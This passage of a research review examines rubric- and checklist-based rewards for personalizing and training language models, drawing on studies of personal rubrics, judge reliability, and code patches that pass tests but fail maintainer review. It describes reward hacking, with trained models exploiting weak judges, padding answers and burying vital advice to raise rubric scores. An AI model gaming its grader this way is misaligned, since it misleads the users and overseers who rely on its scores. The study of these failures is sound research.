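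A criterion such as "writes in complete sentences" could pass the filter for almost everyone, so a further step trains the model to propose criteria that tell people apart. This step uses the rubric to score the user's next text and several imitations by other models, and gives a high reward only if the real text scores above every imitation. When Qiu and colleagues based the reward only on whether the real text met the criteria, nearly all the imitations of Amazon reviews and news headlines met them too.

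The full method gave these results on new texts. Each figure is the share of texts that met every criterion on the user's rubric, according to a judge.

| Task | The user's own text | Best imitation | Model without the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separate a user's text from generic model output, but barely separate it from the best imitation. The imitation may be that good, or the rubrics may miss a remaining difference. Nobody asked the users, so the results fit either explanation. Another version of the reward gave gaps of 0.3, 3.6 and 5.4 points on the three tasks, so the size of the gap depends on details of the training.

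A deeper problem with using people's own writing as the standard is that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a review may want it to be clearer or funnier than anything they would write themselves. A rubric based on resemblance to their writing would count that improvement as an error. Qiu and colleagues concede that only the individual can ultimately say what they prefer, and they describe their rubrics as a proxy.

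Zhang and colleagues' P-GenRM learns from choices instead, which are closer to what people want from a chatbot. The model reads some of a user's earlier choices, describes what the user seems to care about, and writes a weighted rubric for each question. Because the rubric is new each time, it can include criteria that a stability filter would discard, such as wanting short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. Adapting the description to the question seems to help. In a comparison that used o3 as the judge, it raised accuracy on PRISM to 63.9%, from 58.5% with one fixed description of the user.

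After training, P-GenRM predicted 65.3% of users' choices on PRISM and 72.7% on a set from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used versions of both sets that earlier researchers had filtered for questions on which tastes differ. A reward model of the same size, trained on everyone's choices together without information about whose choice it was predicting, reached 63.3% and 67.2%. Using information about the individual therefore added 2 points on PRISM and 5.5 on the Chatbot Arena set, though these gaps also reflect other differences in how the two models work.

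Zhang and colleagues then had P-GenRM write 16 rubrics for each user and 8 more from the choices of similar users, and averaged the scores. This raised accuracy to 68.1% and 75.9%. Using only the eight similar users gave 57.7% and 66.9%, and using 16 similar users instead of 8 was worse than using none. So even users the model had grouped by similar taste were poor substitutes for the individual.

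During training, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting users' choices and for covering their stated preferences. Where no stated preferences were available, a model made them up. Rewarding only coverage gave 60.9% on PRISM, rewarding only correct predictions gave 62.7%, and rewarding both gave 63.8%. Stated preferences seem to add some information to what choices provide, but they don't replace choices.

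### Predicting how satisfied someone will be

A choice between two answers shows only which one a person prefers at the time. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026), five volunteers had longer conversations with chatbots that played fictional characters, and rated their satisfaction at 5,133 points along the way. Tastes in role-play vary a lot. One person enjoys a relationship that develops slowly, while another wants conflict from the start.

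Zhu and colleagues had a model write a personal rubric for each volunteer, based on the differences between replies the volunteer had rated high and low. A judge then used the rubric to score replies from the volunteer's other conversations. For pairs of replies that the volunteer had rated differently, Zhu and colleagues measured the proportion that the judge put in the same order as the volunteer. Guessing would give 0.5.

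The personal rubrics averaged 0.613 and a general rubric 0.507 when the judge also saw the volunteer's next message, which can reveal how they felt. Without that message, the personal rubrics fell to 0.551, not far above chance, and the general one to 0.480. The lower figures are the relevant ones for choosing a reply before the user has seen it.

The averages also hide large differences between the volunteers. With the next message visible, the personal rubrics reached 0.743 and 0.712 for two of them but only 0.526 to 0.544 for the other three, and the general rubric scored slightly higher for one of those three. Some people's tastes may be easier to write down, or some people may rate more consistently. Five volunteers are too few to tell how common such high or low scores are.

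Zhu and colleagues then ranked 16 chatbots for each of the five volunteers, and no chatbot came first for all of them. Models trained on the volunteers' past messages held the conversations in their place, and a judge scored the replies with each volunteer's rubric. The five rubrics therefore lead to different choices, but the volunteers took no part in the ranking and might not have made those choices themselves.

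### Whose scores to use

In all of these studies, a judge decides whether an answer meets a personal criterion. Pan and colleagues, whose interval test checks whether a rubric determines a winner under every allowed weighting, also measured how much it matters who does the scoring. They used MultiPref, in which four people compare each pair of chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and say which is better overall.

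Under their rule, an answer wins only if it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. They applied the rule first to a rater's own scores on the three criteria, then to the average scores of the other three raters. In 2,707 comparisons, both versions produced a winner and the rater had an overall preference. The winner differed from the rater's preferred answer 16 times (0.6%) when the rule used the rater's own scores and 780 times (28.8%) when it used the other raters' averages.

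This is strong evidence for personal scoring, because only the source of the scores changed, while the comparisons, the criteria and the verdicts to be predicted stayed the same. Averaging does not explain the gap, since using a single other rater's scores produced one of about the same size. Of the 80 raters, 73 had fewer errors with their own scores and none had more. People who share a list of criteria can evidently disagree about which answer is more helpful, so a list can contain the right criteria and still fail a user when someone else applies it.

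The 0.6% is weaker evidence for checklists. As with the HUMAINE comparisons, a rater's general liking for one answer may have influenced both their scores and their verdict. The raters also had to read and score every answer themselves, whereas a rubric is meant to let a judge do that for them, even when the user writes the criteria.

The result also doesn't cover trade-offs. If a rater finds one answer more helpful and the other more truthful, the rule picks no winner and the comparison isn't counted. The raters' own scores therefore did almost perfectly on comparisons that didn't require weighing one criterion against another, but a checklist also has to handle cases where criteria conflict.

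Pan and colleagues tried to settle some of those conflicts by learning each rater's weights from up to four earlier choices. For example, if two answers are equally harmless and differ as much in helpfulness as in truthfulness, a rater who prefers the more helpful answer to the more truthful one must give helpfulness more weight. Ruling out weights that contradicted a rater's choices produced 110 new verdicts. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of these cases, and the verdict was wrong in 16 of them, or 15.1%. This error rate is much better than guessing, but about 20 times the rate in cases without a conflict.

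Collecting more choices, up to eight per rater, did not help. The method produced only 98 new verdicts, because the number of raters whose choices didn't fit any set of weights rose from two to four. Those raters may have chosen carelessly, or their trade-offs may have depended on the question, which a fixed weighted sum can't represent.

### From predicting choices to better answers

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing reward models and judges can recognize the answer that suits a particular user. They used 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a short list of things the answer for that user should cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered the list and one that avoided it. Gemini-3-Flash itself did best, picking the intended answer 75.94% of the time on lifestyle questions and slightly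 less often on art and society.

Ma and colleagues present this as a failure to personalize, but by default the models received no information about the user. Even so, they were correct about three-quarters of the time. One reason is that personal criteria overlap with what most people want. Another may be that the rejected answers were a little worse in general. Human annotators rated them between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the intended answers.

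Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made the models less accurate. First turning those questions into a list of likely criteria usually restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level, which is some evidence for using written criteria to pass on what is known about a person. A judge that received the actual criteria agreed with the annotators on 97.5% of the pairs. But the answers had been written to satisfy or avoid those criteria, the annotators scored them against the same list, and the users never saw either answer. Because the benchmark's design assumes that the list captures what the user wants, its results can't show whether it does.

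A reward model that picks the right answer from a pair may still be of little use for producing good ones. Ma and colleagues used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also to train that model. They then ranked the six by accuracy on the benchmark and by the quality of the resulting answers, which a judge scored against the users' lists. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. They call their benchmark a faithful predictor of results in practice, and it did better than two earlier ones, but with only six models these correlations could easily be due to chance.

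*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) found a similarly weak connection when it compared models' answers with text the users had written. Some methods predicted a user's choices far better than others, but the resulting answers were about equally good by this measure. Resemblance to a user's own text is an imperfect standard here too. Still, the finding makes sense, because predicting a choice means comparing two finished answers, while guiding a model means scoring everything it might write, including answers unlike any the user has judged.

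## Training experiments that optimize models against checklists

The theorem on omitted attributes suggests that training a model on an incomplete rubric could help users at first and harm them later. Since 2025, researchers have found both effects, sometimes in the same training run.

### What rubric training improves

Gunjal and colleagues compared Rubrics as Rewards with simpler training in which a judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Their best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The HealthBench gain may overstate the improvement because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned what this judge rates highly would have scored well even if its answers were no better. The smaller GPQA-Diamond gain is harder to attribute to the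 judge because multiple-choice questions have correct answers.

A second experiment tested models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training. The model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Training with a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and using rubrics written without a reference raised it to 32.0%. Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers raised it to 35.9%, and physicians' rubrics raised it to 34.8%. Both rubrics and reference answers therefore helped.

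Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues reported similar gains in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). They had a model turn each user's instruction into a checklist, scored answers against it, and used the scores to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved the model on all five tests. The model gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which check whether answers follow detailed instructions, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose by 3 points. A checklist drawn from an instruction contains what the user said, so it should help most on tests of following instructions, and it helps less with preferences the user didn't mention.

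The best evidence from people comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), in which Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model to write research plans. Another model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten rubric items from each. In the example they show, half of the items check requirements stated in the goal, and half check features that the goal doesn't mention but that the source paper's researchers had found necessary. Such a rubric benefits from hindsight that a user writing their own criteria doesn't have.

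Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained model and the base model for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plans 70.0% of the time and gave them an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the base model's. They rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

The plans had become worse in other ways. The trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on how clear a plan was to carry out and 36.4% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. The grading instructions asked for plans that were efficient in cost and effort, but the grader, a frozen copy of the base model, seems to have applied this badly. As training went on, it rated the plans as more efficient, while a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, rated them as less efficient. The two judges' overall scores also diverged after about 120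 training steps, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, before the worst of the divergence. The experts' 70% figure applies to that model.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A rising score can mislead because the judge credits answers for criteria they don't meet, or because answers meet the criteria and are still poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish these two problems. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

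They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked each judge's verdicts, using the same rubrics and answers. On the base model's answers, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

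At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger models trained with the weaker judge learned to exploit it in the same way.

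The judge sometimes accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, such as those that gave a recommendation without the required reason. It also credited claims that the answer only implied and accepted related ideas in place of the required ones. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in almost the same proportions.

With the weaker judge, the model's HealthBench score, which another model graded, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. It then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the scores from the weaker judge kept rising. With the stronger judge, the model finished at 0.316. Better judging helps, and if bad judging were the only problem, stronger models would gradually solve it.

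### When the answers meet the rubric and still get worse

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers to 500 questions from the base model and the medical model trained with the stronger judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Because the same judges made both comparisons, their ability to apply the rubric can't be the main explanation for the reversal.

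Their ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, made without the rubric, show what had changed.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, apparently mainly because they made more claims overall. When the model met more criteria on a question, it also made more false claims, but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed.

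The judges in the second comparison were in effect using a different rubric, a general one that penalized the trained model's habits. Their instructions named the five qualities in the table, described what each score meant, and required them to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The reversal therefore shows that the training rubrics omitted qualities the researchers considered important, but not that those qualities are hard to put into words.

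Most of the criteria rewarded answers for including something. When a model sorted 12,956 of them by type, such criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight. About half the weight went to specific statements, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The rest went to lists of symptoms or other items, mentions of a topic, safety warnings, and matters of style such as plain language. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Style arguably belongs in neither group, but the share for including things is still 78.9% without it.

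Rubric writers easily create this imbalance. If they know the subject, they can list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't list all the ways an answer can be misleading, padded or overconfident. Accordingly, the share of criteria for including things that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety warnings, which a model can add to almost any answer.

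The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on things an answer should avoid. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, the judges still tended to prefer the trained model when they had the rubric and the base model when they didn't, but much less strongly. The answers had also deteriorated less, but the balance of the physicians' rubrics can't explain that, because the model was still the one trained on the original rubrics. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the results could be due to chance differences between runs.

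### How cheap criteria make up for a vital one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation for the same reversal: the weighted sum lets a model make up for one failure with unrelated successes. The study trained two small Qwen models on rubrics for medical questions. It then graded their answers for coverage, using HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation, and for appropriateness, using a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set was part of the training.

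In the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have considered the training a success. When one user wrote, "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

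Suppose the rubric for such a question has one vital item with weight 10, a clear statement of when to go to the emergency room, and six easy items with weight 3 each, such as giving fluids and using a thermometer. Answer A meets the vital item and two easy ones about warning signs, so it scores 16/28, or 0.57. Answer B misses the vital item but meets all six easy ones, so it scores 18/28, or 0.64. B scores higher even though it leaves out what the parent most needs to know.

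The vital item and the two about warning signs can instead form a group that earns credit only if an answer meets all three. The other four items then form a second group. Answer A still scores 16/28, but answer B gets credit only for the second group and drops to 12/28, or 0.43.

Grouping also changes what is worth learning. If the model's chances of meeting the different items are independent, raising its chance of meeting item *i* from 0 to 1 adds this much to the expected score:

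$$\frac{\text{weight of the group}}{\text{total weight}}\times\prod_{j\ne i}p_j,$$

where the product runs over the other items in the group and *p* is the model's chance of meeting each one. Take a model that meets the vital item 10% of the time and one of the warning-sign items 90% of the time. Learning the other warning-sign item adds only 0.57 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.05, compared with 0.11 under the plain sum. Learning the vital item, once both of the others are at 90%, adds 0.46 instead of 0.36. The easy items are worth little until the model gets the vital one right.

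The researchers looked for this incentive before any training by editing the base model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them. Mentioning a checklist item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric score by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless rewording. When the criteria were grouped, mentioning an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8 points. The benefit of grouping therefore seems to come more from removing the reward for padding than from penalizing a missing recommendation.

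The full method, ProRubric, has a model sort the criteria into two to five groups, rewrite each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, and add a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. Training on these rubrics gave an appropriateness score of 36.8, which recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost but is still far below the base model's 54.1. Coverage rose to 35.0. An answer can still make up for failing one group by earning points in another. After training, answers averaged about 9,800 characters, up from 3,000.

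### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mostly to summing the criteria. The first study's evidence is correlational, because every training run used the same kind of rubric and combined the criteria in the same way. The second study varied both, so it can help separate the two explanations, although its researchers emphasize only one. The results below are from the second study's smaller model, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

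| How the researchers rewarded the model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with critical items counting triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
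| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, with one criterion added | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that summing them causes some of the loss. Keeping the sum but adding one criterion recovered 8.2 points. The new criterion required answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Its absence therefore accounts for about as much of the loss as the sum does. Combining the two changes, by using ProRubric with the extra criterion, recovered 17.1 points, about as much as the two separate gains added together.

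The researchers don't count the extra criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria, so using it is close to training for the test. That is a fair reason not to present 43.1 as the method's score, but it doesn't count against the explanation that the model neglects appropriateness because nothing on the list rewards it. Adding the criterion might have worked better with a more accurate judge. When a stronger model reviewed a sample of cases in which the training judge had marked the new criterion as unmet, it overturned more than half of those verdicts.

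Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list also worked well for Gunjal and colleagues, but it tests the sum less cleanly than grouping does. The judge can mark an answer down for something that isn't on the list, so part of the gain may come from the judge filling gaps in the rubric.

Other tests also point to omissions. In a small set of medical answers, adding correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for raised the ordinary rubric score by 41 points and the ProRubric score by 49, so grouping criteria doesn't remove the reward for saying too much. Grouping criteria without rewriting them helped little in science, where criteria require things like a derivation rather than a mention. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost on a general measure of appropriateness, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria,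 recovered 7.5.

Tripling the weight of critical items had no effect, which suggests that adjusting a rubric's weights may not fix it. A larger weight helps little if the model seldom meets the item, since it can still earn points on easier ones. Limiting length made answers 42% shorter but no more appropriate, so padding is not the whole problem.

The measured loss depends heavily on which model grades the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge for the figures in the table, agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another. It measured a 28.1-point drop in appropriateness, while a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of only 8.2 points. The second judge often passed answers that included the key advice but buried it.

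### Fields where training helped

The judges also compared whole answers without seeing any criteria. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the base model won against the model trained on a weighted sum, leaving out ties and cases where a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
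| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing, and both leaned toward it in dialogue. So optimizing against a checklist doesn't always make answers worse, even with a plain sum. The model's appropriateness also rose by 16 points in writing. The researchers can't say why, but they suggest that a writing model may work the extra material into a piece instead of attaching it at the end.

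Writing did best, which is surprising because Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria explained less of readers' choices in fiction than in most other fields. One possible reason is that the base model wrote so poorly that almost any sensible criteria would improve it. Another is that model judges share preferences with the models that wrote the rubrics. Neither would mean that the trained model suits a particular reader.

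### Changing the rubric during training

A model gets better at exploiting a fixed rubric as it learns what the rubric rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed continually revising incomplete lists, and two projects from 2025 do something similar. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues use a model to compare answers from the model in training with those from a reference model and turn the differences into new criteria. For example, if the answers start to include many irrelevant warnings, a criterion penalizing them can be added to the rubric. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

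DR Tulu, by Shao, Asai and colleagues, is a model that searches the web and writes long research reports. Its rubrics change during training to reflect what the searches find and how the model's current reports differ from one another. It matched or beat several much more expensive commercial systems on four tests. But the project also trained the model to search, so the result doesn't show how much the changing rubrics contributed. In both projects a model decides which new criteria matter, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof the person revises the list.

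A simpler idea is to ignore part of the rubric at random. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. If two criteria are nearly the same, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only a quarter of the time, so the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria together, which worked better.

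GPT-4o-mini judged the models during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as a stronger judge to check the results. Without dropping any criteria, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Dropping half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

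But dropout hardly changed the peak. The science model without dropout had reached 67.5% before declining, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did. The study shows that dropout makes a weak judge harder to fool, but not whether the rubrics are missing criteria, because the stronger judge also graded answers with rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without a stronger judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap narrows while the model is learning to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing or widened again roughly when the panel's scores peaked. The method can help detect a bad judge but not a bad rubric, because the answers it uses for comparison were written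 to satisfy the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric first

Sadler suggested testing a marking scheme by looking for work that meets every criterion but isn't good. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar search before training begins. One model writes an answer that satisfies every item but contains a deliberate flaw, a second confirms that the flaw is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. These steps repeat for up to seven rounds. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the name.

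The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.09% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 73.97% for the best rival method and 70.11% for rubrics written in a single attempt. They had hardly any more items than before, so the gain came from better criteria. The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics from each method and had GPT-4.1 judge the results. The repair method came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style.

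The search can find only flaws that a model recognizes as flaws. Putting Paris in Asia is a factual error, but whether a travel plan with no free afternoons is bad depends on the traveler.

### Limiting how far training goes

Developers can also penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior, a form of the mild optimization that theorists recommend. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3 even with the ordinary weighted sum, but preserved only a third of the gain in coverage. ProRubric with a weaker penalty gave a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5. The paper describes the penalty as restoring appropriateness by stopping the model from learning. Someone satisfied with the base model might still prefer that tradeoff.

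Another approach uses the rubric only to select training answers. The same researchers trained the base model to imitate a public collection of answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric. Appropriateness rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and coverage rose by about as much as it did with ProRubric, but the model's score on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points. Choosing the best of six is mild optimization too, which may explain part of the gain in appropriateness. The quality of the model that wrote the answers may also have contributed.

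### Model judges and actual users

Of the experiments described here in detail, only Goel and colleagues' had people compare a trained model's answers with the base model's, and those experts were judging plans for other people's research goals. In the other studies, language models mostly judged which answers were better or worse. Their verdicts can show that a rubric score has diverged from some broader idea of quality, but not whether the person who asked the question would be less satisfied.

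On the science questions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's long answers in nearly every decided comparison, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the base model's shorter ones. The long answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed completeness and focus differently. Users could differ in the same way. The training may have worked for a student who wants everything about a topic in one place, but someone who wants a quick answer would be worse off.

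These experiments also train one model for everybody, using rubrics that vary by question but not by person. A user who has their own list could put it in the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their medical rubrics to check their method for finding the stopping point. The untrained model scored 0.75 with the criteria in its prompt, while the model trained with the weaker judge never scored above 0.38 without them.

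## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Language models judged most of the answers in the training experiments, but a company that runs an AI product can ask its users. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied AI overviews, the AI-written summaries that search engines show above their ordinary results. An unnamed search company used a pop-up below the overview to ask some users how satisfied they were with the overview, from 1 to 5. About 5,400 people gave ratings, covering 6,589 searches. Another 31 people did assigned search tasks in a laboratory and rated the overview after each query.

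### Quality scores and satisfaction

Developers usually score overviews on general qualities, such as whether the text answers the query and whether the sources support it. On 1,318 searches kept for testing, these scores had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.32 with users' ratings. The scores with the highest correlations measured whether the overview answered the query. Scores for faithfulness to the sources all had correlations below 0.1, probably because few people check the sources. These low correlations don't mean faithfulness is unimportant, because someone who believes a false summary can still be satisfied with it.

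Rubrics did slightly better. A model wrote a rubric for each query without seeing the overview, and a judge used it to predict the rating. The predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual ratings, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ratings. The same judge did just as well without a rubric, at 0.35, although in the laboratory the rubric raised the correlation from 0.23 to 0.30. But these rubrics described what a good answer to the query would contain, and included nothing about the person asking.

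Wang and colleagues then added what each user did: how long the overview was on screen, which results the user looked at or clicked, and what they searched for next. Their method has a model interpret each action before it predicts the rating. After training on 5,271 other rated searches, it reached 0.46. Some of that gain came from the training, so it is fairer to compare one untrained model with and without the user's actions. That model scored 0.41 with them and 0.35 without them. It scored 0.36 when it saw the actions but not the overview, so on the search logs a user's actions predicted the rating about as well as the overview's text did, although the text mattered much more in the laboratory.

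Users' actions are hard to interpret. One person viewed an overview about laying out a conference poster for 43 seconds, then searched for a two-column poster and a color scheme. The user ticked "Too Verbose" as a reason for dissatisfaction and left "Not What I Wanted" blank, though the searches look like those of someone who didn't get what they needed. Behavior also comes too late to help choose an answer, as do the next messages that improved Zhu and colleagues' personal satisfaction rubrics.

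Even a perfect rubric would not have reached a correlation of 1 here. Most users contributed a single search, so there is no way to tell from the data whether a low rating reflects a bad overview or a harsh rater.

### Who leaves a rating

People who rate a product may differ from those who don't. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 30,000 conversations with an assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and do-it-yourself projects. The assistant asked for a rating at the end, and users gave one in 16.7% of conversations. The ratings clustered at 1 and 5, so people with moderate opinions probably tended not to answer. A rubric based on these ratings would reflect the views of the most pleased and most annoyed users.

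Ferreira and colleagues also had three people read 100 of the rated conversations and guess how satisfied each user had been. The readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with one another but only 0.24 with the users' own, which suggests that outside judges can agree with one another and still misread the person they are judging for. The researchers think the readers applied stricter standards, since they gave an average of 2.7 while users gave 3.4. However, the sample contained 20 conversations at each rating, so the users' average in it was 3, and the readers were only a little stricter. The readers may instead have guessed poorly because they didn't know what the user had hoped for or how dinner turned out.

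### Code that passes its tests

Automated software tests are the strictest kind of checklist. A program marks every item, so no judge can misread one. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses 500 real problems from open-source projects. It counts a model's patch, or proposed change to the code, as correct if it passes the tests. In the projects themselves, a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to merge it.

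METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by five models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. They were not told who had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

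After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, errors the tests were meant to catch but missed. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional patches that passed fell short on code quality.

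METR doesn't regard the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. Maintainers also approved only 68% of the patches their projects had once accepted, so no checklist could match all their overall judgments.

METR's earlier comparison, *Research Update* (2025), shows in more detail what tests leave out. METR staff reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that each would take a person 26 minutes to fix on average. The reviewers answered five yes-no questions about each patch, although METR called the review holistic.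 Their objections could have been written as criteria on a longer checklist.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer list of criteria for judging code patches. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers turned their standards into weighted rubrics and marked some criteria as blockers. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, however well it does on the other criteria.

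In one task, a model has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The program's output was the same either way, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Ordinary tests compare outputs, so they would miss this problem, but the maintainer could state the objection in a sentence.

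The maintainers also tried to cheat their own rubrics with bad patches, and wrote good patches in unexpected ways to see whether the rubrics would wrongly reject them. OpenAI has found that existing coding benchmarks can reject good patches because some tests are written to check one particular change. Such rejections seem to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

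FrontierCode is good evidence that experts can write down much of what they look for. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours, though, and nobody would spend that long on a rubric for one chatbot answer. Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on another benchmark, but that figure comes from its own analysis of models' attempts, not from blind reviews like METR's.

A reviewer's reluctance to accept a patch can also have causes outside the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which developers said how willing they would be to accept, without asking for further explanation, a change that had passed automated checks. For changes that reorganize code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. Those who were less willing may have good reasons, since a colleague can answer questions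 later. But a rubric that scores only the code would not capture this preference, even if it described good code perfectly.

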